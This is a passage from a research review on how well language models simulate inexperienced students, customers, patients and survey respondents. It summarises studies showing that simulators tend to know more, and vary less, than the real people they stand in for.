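The fidelity scores come from real students, so they are some of the most useful evidence on any of these remedies. In chess, individual training also beat Maia-2, which distinguishes players only by their rating and scored 0.454. In one position where three players chose different moves, Maia-2 predicted the same move for all of them, while the three individually trained simulators each predicted the right one.

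The advantage in maths is much smaller. The trained simulators picked the student's option only 2.6 percentage points more often than GPT-5.4 did when given a description of the student. This score combines correct and incorrect answers, so a simulator can do well by correctly answering the questions the student got right. It doesn't measure how often the simulators reproduced a student's mistake. When Scarlatos and colleagues measured that separately, training on real conversations raised the rate from 2–3% to 5–8%.

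Responsiveness is measured differently, against the correct answer. In chess and maths, a language model wrote the guidance afterwards, so there is no record of how the real students would have reacted to it. Teachers did correct the English learners' essays, but the simulator's task is to supply the teacher's correction, whether or not the learner would have managed it.

### Making a model forget, then teaching it again

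Machine unlearning is training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model. Song, Guo and Lin (2026), in *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models*, used it to simulate a beginner in the programming language Python. They built the simulated beginner for learning by teaching, in which a human student learns a topic by explaining it to someone else. If the simulated beginner already knows the topic, the student may stop explaining and accept its answers.

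They began with Mistral-7B, a small open model, and 2,074 multiple-choice questions on 22 Python concepts. For 16 of the concepts, they trained the model towards plausible wrong answers instead of the correct one, and kept other questions on the same concepts for testing. The original model got about 85% right. Accuracy fell to about 75% after training on the smallest set of questions and to below 50% with the larger sets.

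Song and colleagues then restored some of the knowledge in two ways. In one, they trained the beginner on the correct answers to the questions it had unlearned. In the other, they used a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, as a coach. The coach explained what was wrong with an answer, they trained the beginner on the explanation, and the beginner tried the same question again. For example, before coaching on error handling, the beginner answered that a certain command hid the original error for security reasons. Afterwards, it correctly explained that the command keeps the two errors linked, which helps with debugging.

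Both methods recovered part of the lost accuracy, and coaching recovered more. Lightly unlearned simulated beginners started improving within the first few rounds, while heavily unlearned ones performed poorly for a long time before improving. This resembles a learning curve, but there was no curve from real beginners to compare it with. The abstract says that unlearning gives more novice-like responses than prompting does, but the experiments compare the simulated beginner only with the original model. The paper leaves the comparison with prompting to future work.

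It is also unclear whether training the model to prefer wrong answers removed its knowledge or only stopped the model from using it, and Song and colleagues didn't examine the model's internal state to find out. If the knowledge was still there, the coach was helping the model use what it already knew, whereas a person learning Python for the first time has to acquire that knowledge. The test was also easy, because the model retried the same question the coach had just explained.

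### Using weaker models as the students

The simplest way to avoid surplus knowledge would be to use a model that never had it. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* tested a version of this by treating its 21 models, weak and strong, as a class sitting the exams. It calculated how hard each question was for the models with the Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing:

probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − β)))

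Here θ is the test-taker's ability and β is the question's difficulty. The test-taker has a 50% chance of answering correctly when θ equals β, and a 73% chance when θ is 1 higher than β. Fitting the formula to everyone's answers gives an estimate of β for each question.

How hard a question was for the models correlated with how hard it was for people at 0.13 on the medical exam, about 0.3 on the two verbal tests and 0.39 on SAT maths. On average, that is no better than asking the models how hard the questions are. Of the third of medical questions that people found hardest, 70% were solved by more than 90% of the models. Questions that people found easy but most models failed were very rare. Medical exams largely test recall, and even a fairly weak language model has been trained on more medical text than a student has read.

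Still weaker models may do no better than chance. Llama2-7B got 23% of the four-option SAT maths questions right. A test-taker who guesses on everything fails easy and hard questions equally often, so its results can't be used to tell them apart. A useful stand-in would need to be about as weak as the students, and for similar reasons. Size alone doesn't ensure that. On the Eedi questions, the plain Llama models with three and eight billion parameters predicted difficulty about equally badly (0.31 and 0.30). The Gemma models that did so well for Acquaye and colleagues may have had the right kind of weakness for school maths, but nobody has shown what it consists of.

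These comparisons all used real students' results only to rank the questions. They didn't check whether the weak models chose the same wrong answers as the students, which a tutor would need to know.

### Learning like a student or only scoring like one

A pupil who thinks that 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5 might doubt the method after being told that 2/5 is less than 1/2, so the total is smaller than one of its parts, but a remark about lining up decimal points shouldn't have that effect. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* compares how often simulated students switch to the right answer after a comment on their actual misconception, a comment on a different one, and a bare statement that the answer is wrong. All three rates were similarly high. The simulated students apparently took any criticism as a cue to solve the problem properly, using knowledge they weren't supposed to have.

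High responsiveness in *StudentSim* doesn't rule this out. Its developers trained the simulators to move from a wrong response to the correct one after guidance, and the guidance always addressed the problem at hand. A simulator that corrected itself after any remark would therefore get a perfect score for responsiveness. Real students often stay confused after a good explanation, but a simulator that did the same would be marked as failing.

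Scarlatos and colleagues came closest to comparing how simulated and real students learn. They trained a model to estimate from a conversation which skills a student had mastered, then compared how the estimate changed after the simulated message and after the real one. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the trained simulators scored about 0.88 and the prompted ones between 0.81 and 0.84. But the estimates were rough. When the model was given one case where the student's next answer was right and one where it was wrong, it rated the right answer as more likely to be correct only 66% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The simulators also wrote only one message at a time into a real conversation, so they never had to build on what they had supposedly learned earlier.

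The best of these remedies produce simulated students with somewhat realistic scores, but none has been shown to reproduce how real students learn. To show that, researchers would need to give real and simulated students the same lesson and test both groups on new questions afterwards, preferably again some weeks later. Yuan and colleagues count forgetting as part of learning, but none of the simulators had to retain anything between lessons.

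An imperfect simulated student may still be good enough to train a tutor. *StudentSim* rewarded a chess tutor when its explanations led the pooled simulator, which represents players in general, to a better move. Competitive players judged 90.5% of this tutor's explanations free of misleading errors, compared with 75.7% before the training and 71.6% for a tutor trained with GPT-5.4 as the student. They also rated its teaching slightly higher, at 3.3 out of 5 compared with 3.0 and 3.1. However, this tutor's reward also included a penalty for misdescribing the board and a score for teaching style. The GPT-5.4 version had neither, so the simulated student may not account for all of the improvement. The players also rated only the written explanations, and nobody measured whether learners who read them went on to play better chess.

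## Do simulated users behave like inexperienced real ones?

Like a tutor, a customer-service chatbot has to handle whatever the other person types. Recorded conversations are of little use for testing it, because what a customer says next depends on how the chatbot replied. Hiring people to talk to every new version would be slow and expensive, and they would behave differently each time. So developers often have a second language model play the customer.

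The benchmark τ-bench uses simulated customers to test AI agents, meaning models that can act as well as talk. Its 165 tasks are set at an online shop and an airline. The simulated customer receives a written brief, and the agent receives the company's rules and a set of tools for changing its database. The agent succeeds if it makes exactly the right changes and gives the customer all the information the brief calls for.

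*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a simulated customer who wants to exchange a keyboard for one with clicky switches and a thermostat for one that works with Google Home. The customer's brief includes the order number and says that if the shop has no full-size clicky keyboard with an RGB backlight, the customer would rather exchange only the thermostat. A real customer might have to look for the order number, might not know what the switches are called, and probably wouldn't decide to exchange only the thermostat until hearing that the keyboard was unavailable.

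The model can also add knowledge of its own. In *The "Curse of Knowledge" in LLM Query Simulation*, Ma, Wanyan and colleagues (2026) studied models that play people using a search engine. In one case, the person has a friend who is worried about mad cow disease after a trip to the UK. A model's query included "variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob", the name of the human form of the disease. None of the real people given the same background had used that name, which someone would normally learn from the search results.

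Ma and colleagues looked for such terms in 77,004 simulated queries on 100 topics. The terms made up 7.4% of the meaningful concepts in the queries and appeared in 97 of the topics, although human checkers confirmed only about two thirds of those they examined. None of the prompts eliminated the problem, but selecting among the finished queries removed 99% of the detected cases.

### People and models as customers

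In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer across all 165 τ-bench tasks and compared them with 31 simulators. The people and the simulators all talked to the same agent, GPT-5.2. The table compares people's messages with those of GPT-4o, a fairly typical simulator.

| Share of customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
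|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Containing a polite phrase | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Proposing a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

In one task, the agent asked for a name, a postcode and, if possible, an order number. The human customer typed "Daiki Johnson 80273" and took eight turns to finish. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, gave these details in complete sentences, explained that it didn't remember the order number, and finished in three turns. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose simulators, and reached 77.8% with the most favourable ones.

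Zhou and colleagues combined several comparisons into a score out of 100. For each feature of behaviour, they calculated

similarity = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

where M is the simulator's rate and H is the human rate. GPT-4o's similarity on short messages is therefore only 100 × 2 × 1 / 30, or about 7. The full score also covers how often the agent succeeds and how the customer rates it afterwards. The best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7.

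Prompting GPT-5-mini to act more like a real customer had mixed results. Zhou and colleagues told it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and push back. Its share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people on the same tasks. But its share of messages expressing uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the 6% for people, and its overall score dropped from 70.9 to 64.6.

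### Why the two τ-bench studies seem to disagree

Seshadri and colleagues kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the model playing the customer. The agent's success rate on the 115 shop tasks was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A developer who switched simulators between product versions could easily mistake a difference of that size for an improvement in the product.

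They then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. With US participants, the agent succeeded on the hardest tasks more often than it had in simulation (30.8% vs. 0%), but on moderately difficult tasks less often (39.0% vs. 60%). Zhou and colleagues, by contrast, found that simulation mostly inflated success rates.

Much of the disagreement probably comes from how Seshadri and colleagues chose their tasks. They ran each task five times with GPT-4o as the customer, then picked three tasks with no successes, three with one success, and so on up to five. The simulated success rate on the hardest group was therefore zero by design, so the human rate could only match or exceed it. Some tasks may have landed in that group by chance. An agent that solves a task in 20% of simulated conversations has a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of failing it five times in a row. Zhou and colleagues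 instead sorted tasks by average success across all their simulators, which depends much less on luck in a few runs.

The same design fixes the average simulated success rate at 50%. The agent averaged 45.2% with US participants, so simulated customers were easier overall in this study too. The agent did much worse with people on moderate tasks. Bad luck in the simulated runs can't easily explain that result either, though the group contains only three tasks.

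The studies also used different agents. Only Zhou and colleagues included the airline, and they discarded conversations in which a model judged the participant careless, which may have raised the human success rate. Both studies gave people much the same brief as the simulators, so neither can show how much harder the agent's job would be if customers had to work out for themselves what they wanted.

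Simulated customers can also mislead developers about why an agent fails. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulators. The customer alone caused 62% of the failures with people but 40% of those with simulators. A developer relying on simulation would see too many of the agent's mistakes and too few misunderstandings.

The average also hides differences between groups. The agent succeeded on 50.6% of tasks for white US speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among participants aged 55 and over, the figures were 52.1% and 33.4%. Differences between countries were small and not statistically significant.

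### Simulated patients and medical advice

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing real inexperience. Doctors wrote ten scenarios about everyday medical problems. 1,298 people in the UK then decided what kind of care the scenarios called for, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they thought relevant. Some consulted GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet searches.

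Bean and colleagues also gave the scenarios directly to the three models and repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing the patient. They told GPT-4o that the patient had no medical knowledge and should use simple language.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using a model | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| Real people using a model | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

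The control group, who had no chatbot, chose the right care about as often as people with one, and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition. This means the control group named a relevant condition less than about 48% of the time. Simulated patients did so 60.7% of the time, which would suggest that chatbots help people identify what is wrong, although the real participants did better without them.

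In 16 of 30 real conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the person's first message left out details the chatbot needed, and only seven of those 16 people added more later. The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two thirds to three quarters of all conversations, but people often failed to pick it out. Chatbots suggested 2.2 conditions on average, and about a third of those were correct.

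Choosing among those suggestions takes medical knowledge. GPT-4o named a relevant condition 94.7% of the time when given the scenarios directly, so the model playing the patient had plenty of it. The prompt clearly lowered its performance, but not to the level of real people.

The simulation also didn't show which scenarios people would find difficult. Across scenarios, how often simulated patients named a relevant condition was essentially unrelated to how often real people did. The simulated patients were also far too consistent in choosing care. In 26 of 30 combinations of scenario and chatbot, all ten attempts were right or all ten were wrong. These were 2024 models, and newer chatbots may ask better questions, but a simulated patient who already knows which symptoms matter is a poor test of those questions.

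### Users who correct themselves

A person who holds a mistaken belief will not usually object when a chatbot agrees with it. In *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, Huang (2026) tested whether simulated users behave the same way. Huang took real conversations in which a chatbot explicitly challenged or endorsed something the user said, then had GPT-6 Luna write the user's next message. The table shows how often the user disputed the chatbot's reply, as judged by another model.

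| Chatbot's reply | Real users | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Challenges the user, correctly | 19.3% | 21.1% |
| Challenges the user, incorrectly | 23.8% | 48.8% |
| Endorses a correct claim | 7.2% | 16.2% |
| Endorses an incorrect claim | 12.2% | 58.1% |

Real users responded mainly to whether the chatbot agreed with them, while Luna responded mainly to whether it was right. In one conversation, the user argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole as seen from outside, and the chatbot agreed. The real user then repeated the argument, but Luna, playing that user, explained what was wrong with it.

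This looks like knowledge leakage, although Huang didn't measure what the real users knew. Telling Luna to use only knowledge the user had shown, and to react to whether the chatbot agreed, reduced the effect of the chatbot's correctness by only about a quarter. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 responded to agreement about as strongly as people did. But they disputed the chatbot far too often, and whether it was right still influenced them.

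Simulated users also show more expertise than real ones in longer projects. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, replayed sessions in which people had asked agents to build things such as apps and games. One person making an on-screen aiming aid for a video game complained that it was "just like not updating". GPT-5.6 Terra, playing the same person, told the agent which line of code was wrong and how to fix it. Terra's messages contained code about 3.5 times as often as real users' messages did.

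But simulated users can also be less demanding than the people they represent. In another session, the user wanted a logo and a banner for a video channel. One agent only supplied prompts to paste into an image generator, and the simulated user called the result perfect.

Existing tests of simulators often miss such failures. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues deliberately made simulated users worse in ten ways, for example by changing their goals or telling them to accept broken work. Three existing sets of measures each detected only five or six of the ten changes. Their combined scores were actually higher for the simulated users that accepted broken work.

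### Training a model on users' messages

Chatbots learn to write the assistant's side of a conversation, so one possible remedy is to train a model on the user's side. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) did this in *Flipping the Dialogue*, using 343,951 real conversations between people and ChatGPT. GPT-4o first summarised what each user wanted. The researchers then trained a base model with eight billion parameters to predict each of the user's messages from that summary and the conversation so far, and to predict when the user would stop. They called the result UserLM-8b.

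UserLM-8b opened conversations in more varied words than GPT-4o did and was much better at predicting when people would end the conversation. It was also less likely to answer its own question. In one test, the simulated user asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant replied that it didn't know and asked the user for the answer. When playing the user, GPT-4o gave an answer in 61% of cases, compared with 6% for UserLM-8b.

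Naous and colleagues also report that better assistants make worse simulated users, but their evidence is limited. GPT-4o-mini was better than the stronger GPT-4o at ending conversations, staying in the user's role and keeping to the user's goal, but worse on three other measures. An eight-billion-parameter Llama assistant was worse at predicting real users' messages than a one-billion-parameter one. Across the 31 simulators that Zhou, Sun and colleagues tested, stronger models were not reliably better or worse at playing customers, except in the GPT family, where they tended to be better.

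When UserLM-8b replaced GPT-4o as the simulated user in maths and programming tasks, the assistant, which was also GPT-4o, succeeded 57.4% of the time, down from 74.6%. Naous and colleagues consider the lower figure more realistic, but they didn't have people attempt the same tasks. UserLM-8b often added demands, such as forbidding certain built-in functions, which could make a task harder than it would be with a real user.

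UserLM-8b scored 62.0 for similarity to people on τ-bench, compared with GPT-4o's 71.2. It sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent. Agents succeeded less often with it than with people, which Zhou, Sun and colleagues attribute to its difficulty in following complicated instructions. A simulated user can therefore lower an agent's score without being more realistic.

### Keeping track of what the user knows

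*KnowSim* (Lee, Jin and colleagues, 2026) keeps a record of the simulated user's knowledge outside the model that writes the messages. The record lists the concepts needed to understand a topic, which of them depend on others, and whether the user is unaware of each concept, struggles with it, partly understands it or knows it well.

After each reply, a model labels how well the assistant explained each concept, and fixed rules update the record. A good explanation normally moves the user up one level, but not beyond what their grasp of the prerequisites allows. Too many unfamiliar concepts at once slow the user down. A patient who lacks the basic concepts may therefore learn nothing from a dense answer that would help a doctor.

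Lee and colleagues compared KnowSim with 705 conversations involving people whom a test had classed as novices, intermediate or advanced. When people clearly did better with one assistant than another, KnowSim's simulated users did better with the same assistant 73% to 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Agreement was strongest for novices, which is encouraging for a method that aims to represent missing knowledge. In later simulations, DeepSeek V4 taught novices the most, while Gemini 3.1 Pro was best for advanced users. The human participants had used neither model, so this result still needs checking with people.

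### Which results carry over to real users

Simulated users are good for finding faults that don't depend much on who is asking. If an agent cancels the wrong order after a clear request, the developer has found a real problem, even if the simulated customer was unrealistic.

Simulated users can also support rough comparisons between products. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues used six simulators to rank nine agents, then compared the results with a ranking based on real users' reactions. Nine agents make 36 pairs, and the measure of agreement was

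τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / 36

The highest score was 0.67, with 30 pairs in the right order and six in the wrong order. The simulator that scored highest across all the measures, including realism, reached only 0.44, with 26 pairs in the right order. This accuracy may be enough to rule out a clearly worse agent, but not to choose between two similar ones.

Measuring a product's actual success rate or customer satisfaction requires real people, as does checking that it works equally well for different groups. Satisfaction is on this list because GPT-5.1 rated agents as much more human-like than people did, a bias that matters even more when such ratings are used as training signals. Only real novices can show whether beginners will mention the important symptom, recognise good advice or notice that an answer is wrong.

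Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly in simulation, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds. For a product meant for beginners, those people should be beginners. They should also describe the problem in their own words, because a detailed brief would describe part of it for them.

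## Do simulated survey respondents know as little as real people?

Survey researchers also use language models to stand in for people, a method called silicon sampling. They prompt one model with a series of personas, perhaps a 52-year-old nurse in Ohio who votes Republican and then a 23-year-old student in Texas who doesn't vote, and collect an answer for each. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) explains that this is appealing for political polling because a model can answer thousands of questions at a tiny fraction of the cost of a human poll and might represent people who are hard to reach.

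A model that answers a survey as both a nurse and a student has read far more than either of them would have. Any real sample includes people who don't know the answer to a factual question or have never heard of the product they are rating. If the simulated sample has too few of these people, the survey makes the public look better informed than it is.

### Everyone knows when aluminium melts

The problem appeared in an early study, *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (Aher, Arriaga and Kalai, 2023), which tested whether OpenAI's models could reproduce the wisdom of crowds, the finding that a group's median guess is often close to the truth even though individual guesses vary widely. The researchers created 1,500 simulated people by combining 500 surnames with three titles. The prompt stated that Ms. Huang, for example, could not consult any sources and should make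 her best guess if unsure. The model then filled in her answer.

Five of the ten questions came from an earlier experiment with 52 people. The table shows the median answers, with the interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the answers) in brackets. The model davinci is a version of GPT-3 without post-training.

| Question | Correct answer | People | davinci | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
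| Bones in an adult human | 206 | 190 (108) | 136 (346) | 206 (0) |
| Melting point of aluminium, °C | 660 | 240 (532) | 435 (887) | 660 (0) |
| 100 °C in degrees Fahrenheit | 212 | 200 (195) | 100 (132) | 212 (0) |
| Earth days in a year on Mars | 687 | 365 (376) | 327 (658) | 687 (0) |
| Speed of sound in air, metres per second | 343 | 333 (884) | 348 (365) | 340 (0) |

At least half of GPT-4's simulated people gave exactly the right melting point, while the typical real person was off by hundreds of degrees. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT, the median answer to all ten questions was exactly correct, with no spread. GPT-4's results were the same, except that it rounded the speeds of sound and light.

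Aher and colleagues called this the hyper-accuracy distortion, the tendency of simulated human subjects to answer more accurately than real people do. They suspected that post-training caused it, because the distortion grew across successive versions of GPT-3 that had presumably received more post-training. OpenAI had not published enough about those versions to confirm this. The model without post-training didn't simulate people faithfully either. Its answers varied as people's do, but its median answer was that 100 °C equals 100 °F.

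Simulated respondents can also vary too little, which is a separate problem from knowing too much. When asked how many chromosomes a dog has, most of the respondents simulated by one of the intermediate models gave 38 instead of the correct 78, and the interquartile range was zero.

The distortion also didn't appear in the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. There is no factually correct response to a low offer that a model could have learned from its training data. Simulated players based on the largest model in that experiment nearly always accepted offers of half or more and rarely accepted a dollar or less, as real players do.

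### Digital twins with perfect knowledge

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran the closest retest on newer models in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They created digital twins, which are simulations of particular people, by giving GPT-4.1 each person's answers to more than 500 questions, 85 of them from tests of cognitive ability. Each person and their twin then answered the same new questions in 19 studies with 164 outcomes.

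Two of the studies included questions with objectively correct answers, one about fees and surcharges and the other about online recommendation systems. The twins tended to show perfect knowledge, unlike the people they simulated. Even giving the model a long record of what a person had got right and wrong on earlier tests evidently didn't lead it to get new questions wrong.

Neither Aher's experiment nor this one covered political knowledge, such as which party controls the US Senate. Simulated voters would probably also answer these questions better than real voters do, because news and reference works often repeat such facts, but this hasn't been tested.

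### Opinions about things a respondent has never heard of

Opinions have no correct answers, so accuracy can't show whether a simulated respondent knows too much when giving one. In *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead paired each real item with an invented twin, using obscure supplements, skincare ingredients, food additives, household chemicals, brands and civic organisations. They paired psyllium husk, for example, with "Psyllyer humb". A person who has heard of neither has no facts about either, but a model may have read about the real one. Zhang's paired scenes used a similar comparison to detect when role-playing models used speech their characters couldn't hear.

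The researchers generated 1,158 candidate names and discarded the 697 that at least one tested model claimed to recognise. They ended up with 178 pairs. The real item had a favourable record in 88 pairs and an unfavourable one, such as a documented hazard, in the other 90. Five commercial models from the GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.5 families then rated the items from 1 to 7 while playing people with little knowledge of the subject. In the main condition, the researchers also specified in the prompt that the person had never heard of the specific item.

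The models still rated favourable real items 0.32 points above their twins on average (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.41). The gap ranged from 0.19 to 0.41 points across the five models, and 72 of the 88 items scored higher than their twins.

Asking the simulated people what they knew would not have revealed this. In a separate test with 24 real items, Lee and colleagues told GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash that the simulated person had never heard of an item, then asked whether the person knew it. Neither model claimed to know the item in any of its 96 answers.

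For unfavourable items, the average gap was 0.08 points, too small to distinguish from zero. But this average combines gaps in opposite directions for different subjects.

| Subject | Favourable items, gap from twin | Unfavourable items, gap from twin |
|---|---|---|
| Household chemicals | +0.29 | −0.57 |
| Food additives | +0.51 | −0.15 |
| Skincare | +0.32 | +0.16 |
| Supplements | +0.33 | +0.18 |
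| Civic organisations | +0.05 | +0.24 |
| Brands | +0.51 | +0.63 |

When asked how safe a household chemical would be around the home, the models gave hazardous chemicals lower ratings. When asked how likely the simulated person would be to buy from a company, the models rated a company with a bad record well above one that doesn't exist.

Two kinds of knowledge could produce this pattern: knowing that something is real, and knowing what its record is. Lee and colleagues separate them with

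familiarity = (favourable gap + unfavourable gap) / 2

content = (favourable gap − unfavourable gap) / 2

For household chemicals, familiarity comes to −0.14 and content to 0.43. For brands, familiarity is 0.57 and content −0.06. So the models seem to have used facts about the chemicals, but for brands only the fact that the companies exist. The formulas assume that familiarity raises good and bad items equally and that good and bad facts have equally strong effects, which may not be true. The researchers also grouped the subjects only after seeing the near-zero average. Each subject had its own kind of question, so the experiment can't show whether the subject or the wording caused the reversal.

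The main gap in the evidence is that nobody asked real people who had never heard of psyllium husk to rate it. They might also prefer it to Psyllyer humb, if only because they know the word "husk". Names clearly carry clues, since models without any persona rated invented names based on favourable items 0.79 points above those based on unfavourable ones. Some of the 0.32 points may therefore come from guesses that real people would also make from the name. The experiment shows that the instruction didn't make the models treat real and invented items alike. It doesn't show how far the models' ratings are from those of real novices.

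The effect is also modest. When the same models played experts who could use their knowledge, their ratings of favourable and unfavourable items differed by at least 2.8 points. An error of a third of a point wouldn't make a disliked product look popular, but it could easily change which of two similar products is rated higher.

### Asking for one person or for the whole population

A pollster usually wants to know what share of the public would give each answer. *Emulate or Estimate?* distinguishes two ways to get these shares from a model. In emulation, the model answers as one respondent at a time, and the researcher counts the answers. In estimation, the researcher asks the model for the percentages.

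Excess knowledge affects estimation and emulation differently because a model doesn't have to answer as if it lacked the knowledge when it estimates. A model that has learned that aluminium melts at 660 °C can still estimate that few people know this. To emulate those people accurately, it has to give a wrong answer for most of its simulated respondents.

The paper compares three base models with their post-trained versions on 59 economic questions from a Pew Research Center survey, each with four possible answers. The models simulated the US public as a whole and six groups, such as Republicans and high earners. In emulation, the models wrote free-form answers, and another model matched each one to one of the four options.

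One measure of error is total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and real shares. Suppose people split 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% across four answers. A model that predicts 25% for each is off by 15, 5, 5 and 15 points, a distance of 0.20. If every simulated respondent chooses the most popular answer, the distance is 0.60. A simulated sample without variation can therefore be much less accurate than guessing equal shares with no information about the population.

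The table gives the average distances for the three pairs. Predicting an equal split every time would score 0.271.

| Model | Emulation, base | Emulation, post-trained | Estimation, base | Estimation, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |

The base models were better at emulation in every comparison, but by this measure they hardly beat an equal split. They did better on a second measure, which penalises a near miss on the answer scale less than a distant one, beating the equal split in 20 of 21 comparisons. The post-trained models were better at estimation except in the smallest pair, where the base model was slightly ahead on total variation distance. Claude Opus 4.6, a post-trained model tested only at estimation, had the lowest error overall, 0.142.

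Post-trained models did badly at emulation because their simulated respondents were too alike. Their replies were 8 to 14 times as similar in wording as those of the base models, even though the researchers had raised the sampling temperature to 1.5. The post-trained models also exaggerated the differences between groups to about twice their real size, while the base models shrank them to about 70%.

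*Emulate or Estimate?* suggests that a post-trained model plays an assistant who plays a Republican, so the same character plays every respondent. That assistant is well suited to estimation, because developers trained it to answer factual questions from what it knows. A simpler possibility is that post-training makes all output less random, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations. Some of the error may also come from timing, since Pew collected the answers in 2019 and the models were trained on text from as late as 2024 or 2025.

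*Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* also reports that asking a model to estimate the distribution of poll answers gave more accurate and less overconfident results than having it pose as individuals.

Both papers tested opinions, so it isn't clear that estimation works as well for knowledge. The model still needs information about how common ignorance is. When researchers asked models directly how hard exam questions were for real test-takers, the estimates were only weakly related to the actual results. Estimation also can't replace emulation when a researcher needs the respondents' own words or wants to follow one person's answers through a whole questionnaire.

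### A second model to decide what a respondent knows

Kang and colleagues observe that base models can reproduce many typical false beliefs and wrong methods, though usually less often than people do. They propose keeping emulation but adding a second, post-trained model as a supervisor to control the knowledge used in answers. The supervisor would estimate the probability that a person with the given background knows a particular fact or method, and the system would accept with that probability an answer that uses it.

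Suppose the supervisor estimates that 20% of people like the nurse in Ohio know the melting point of aluminium. The system would keep a correct answer one time in five. Otherwise it would ask the base model again and tell it not to use that fact. Over a large sample, about 20% of such respondents would answer correctly, as long as the instruction worked.

Kang and colleagues have not tested this version. In the version they tested, the supervisor only chose among several replies the base model had written. This kept nearly all of the base model's variety in conversation, so the two kinds of model can work together, but the supervisor wasn't judging what the speaker knew.

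The proposal depends on good estimates of who knows what, and the results on exam questions are not encouraging. It also relies on telling a model not to use a fact, and that kind of instruction failed to equalise the ratings in Lee's experiment.

Deciding separately whether a respondent knows each fact would also produce unrealistic respondents. Suppose 20% of people know each of two related facts. Independent decisions would give only 4% who know both, but real people who know one are more likely to know the other. The supervisor would have to track its earlier decisions about each respondent, as KnowSim does with what a simulated user understands.

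### What a two-hour interview adds

The best results so far come from giving the model much more information about each person. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) simulated 1,052 US adults in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, and a revised version uses Claude Opus 5.5. An AI interviewed each person for about two hours on their life and views. The participants also filled in surveys, played economic games for real money, and repeated the tests two weeks later.

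The table shows how often different methods matched people's answers on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes and circumstances. The model's input never included the person's answer to the question being predicted.

| Method | Answers matched |
|---|---|
| Always choosing the most common answer | 59.3% |
| Simulation from demographics | 60.4% |
| Simulation from other survey answers | 69.3% |
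| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% |
| Simulation from both | 72.8% |
| The same people, two weeks later | 79.5% |

Simulations given only demographics did barely better than choosing the most common answer every time. Simulations given both the interview and the survey closed two thirds of the gap between that baseline and how consistently people repeated their own answers. This success doesn't come just from finding the answers in the transcript. Park and colleagues removed questions that overlapped heavily with the interview. They estimate that the interviews stated the answer to about one in ten of the remaining questions and gave some basis for inferring it for about four in ten.

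The digital twins of Peng and colleagues gained far less from personal information. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, they scored 0.748, compared with 0.746 for simulations given only demographics and 0.629 for random answers. The two results may differ partly because Peng and colleagues chose new questions on a wide range of subjects, from luxury goods to hiring algorithms, which a person's earlier answers may not help predict. Personal information did make their twins somewhat better at telling people apart. The average correlation between simulated and real answers was 0.20 for the twins and 0.15 for simulations given only demographics.

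Even the better simulations differ from one another less than real people do. The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. In Park's simulations, the standard deviation was 70% of the human figure when the simulations were based on demographics and 87% when they were based on the interview and survey.

Simulated people's opinions are also too closely linked to one another. Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, compared personas from 28 models with respondents to the 2024 General Social Survey on 52 attitudes and found much stronger links between attitudes in the personas. In Park's data, a single underlying dimension accounted for 14% of the variation in real people's answers, compared with 43% in simulations based on demographics and 24% in simulations based on the interview and survey.

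This could be another sign of excess knowledge. Someone who rarely follows politics may not know which positions are supposed to go together, while a model has read many arguments that combine them. None of these studies tested that explanation, and stereotyping would produce the same pattern.

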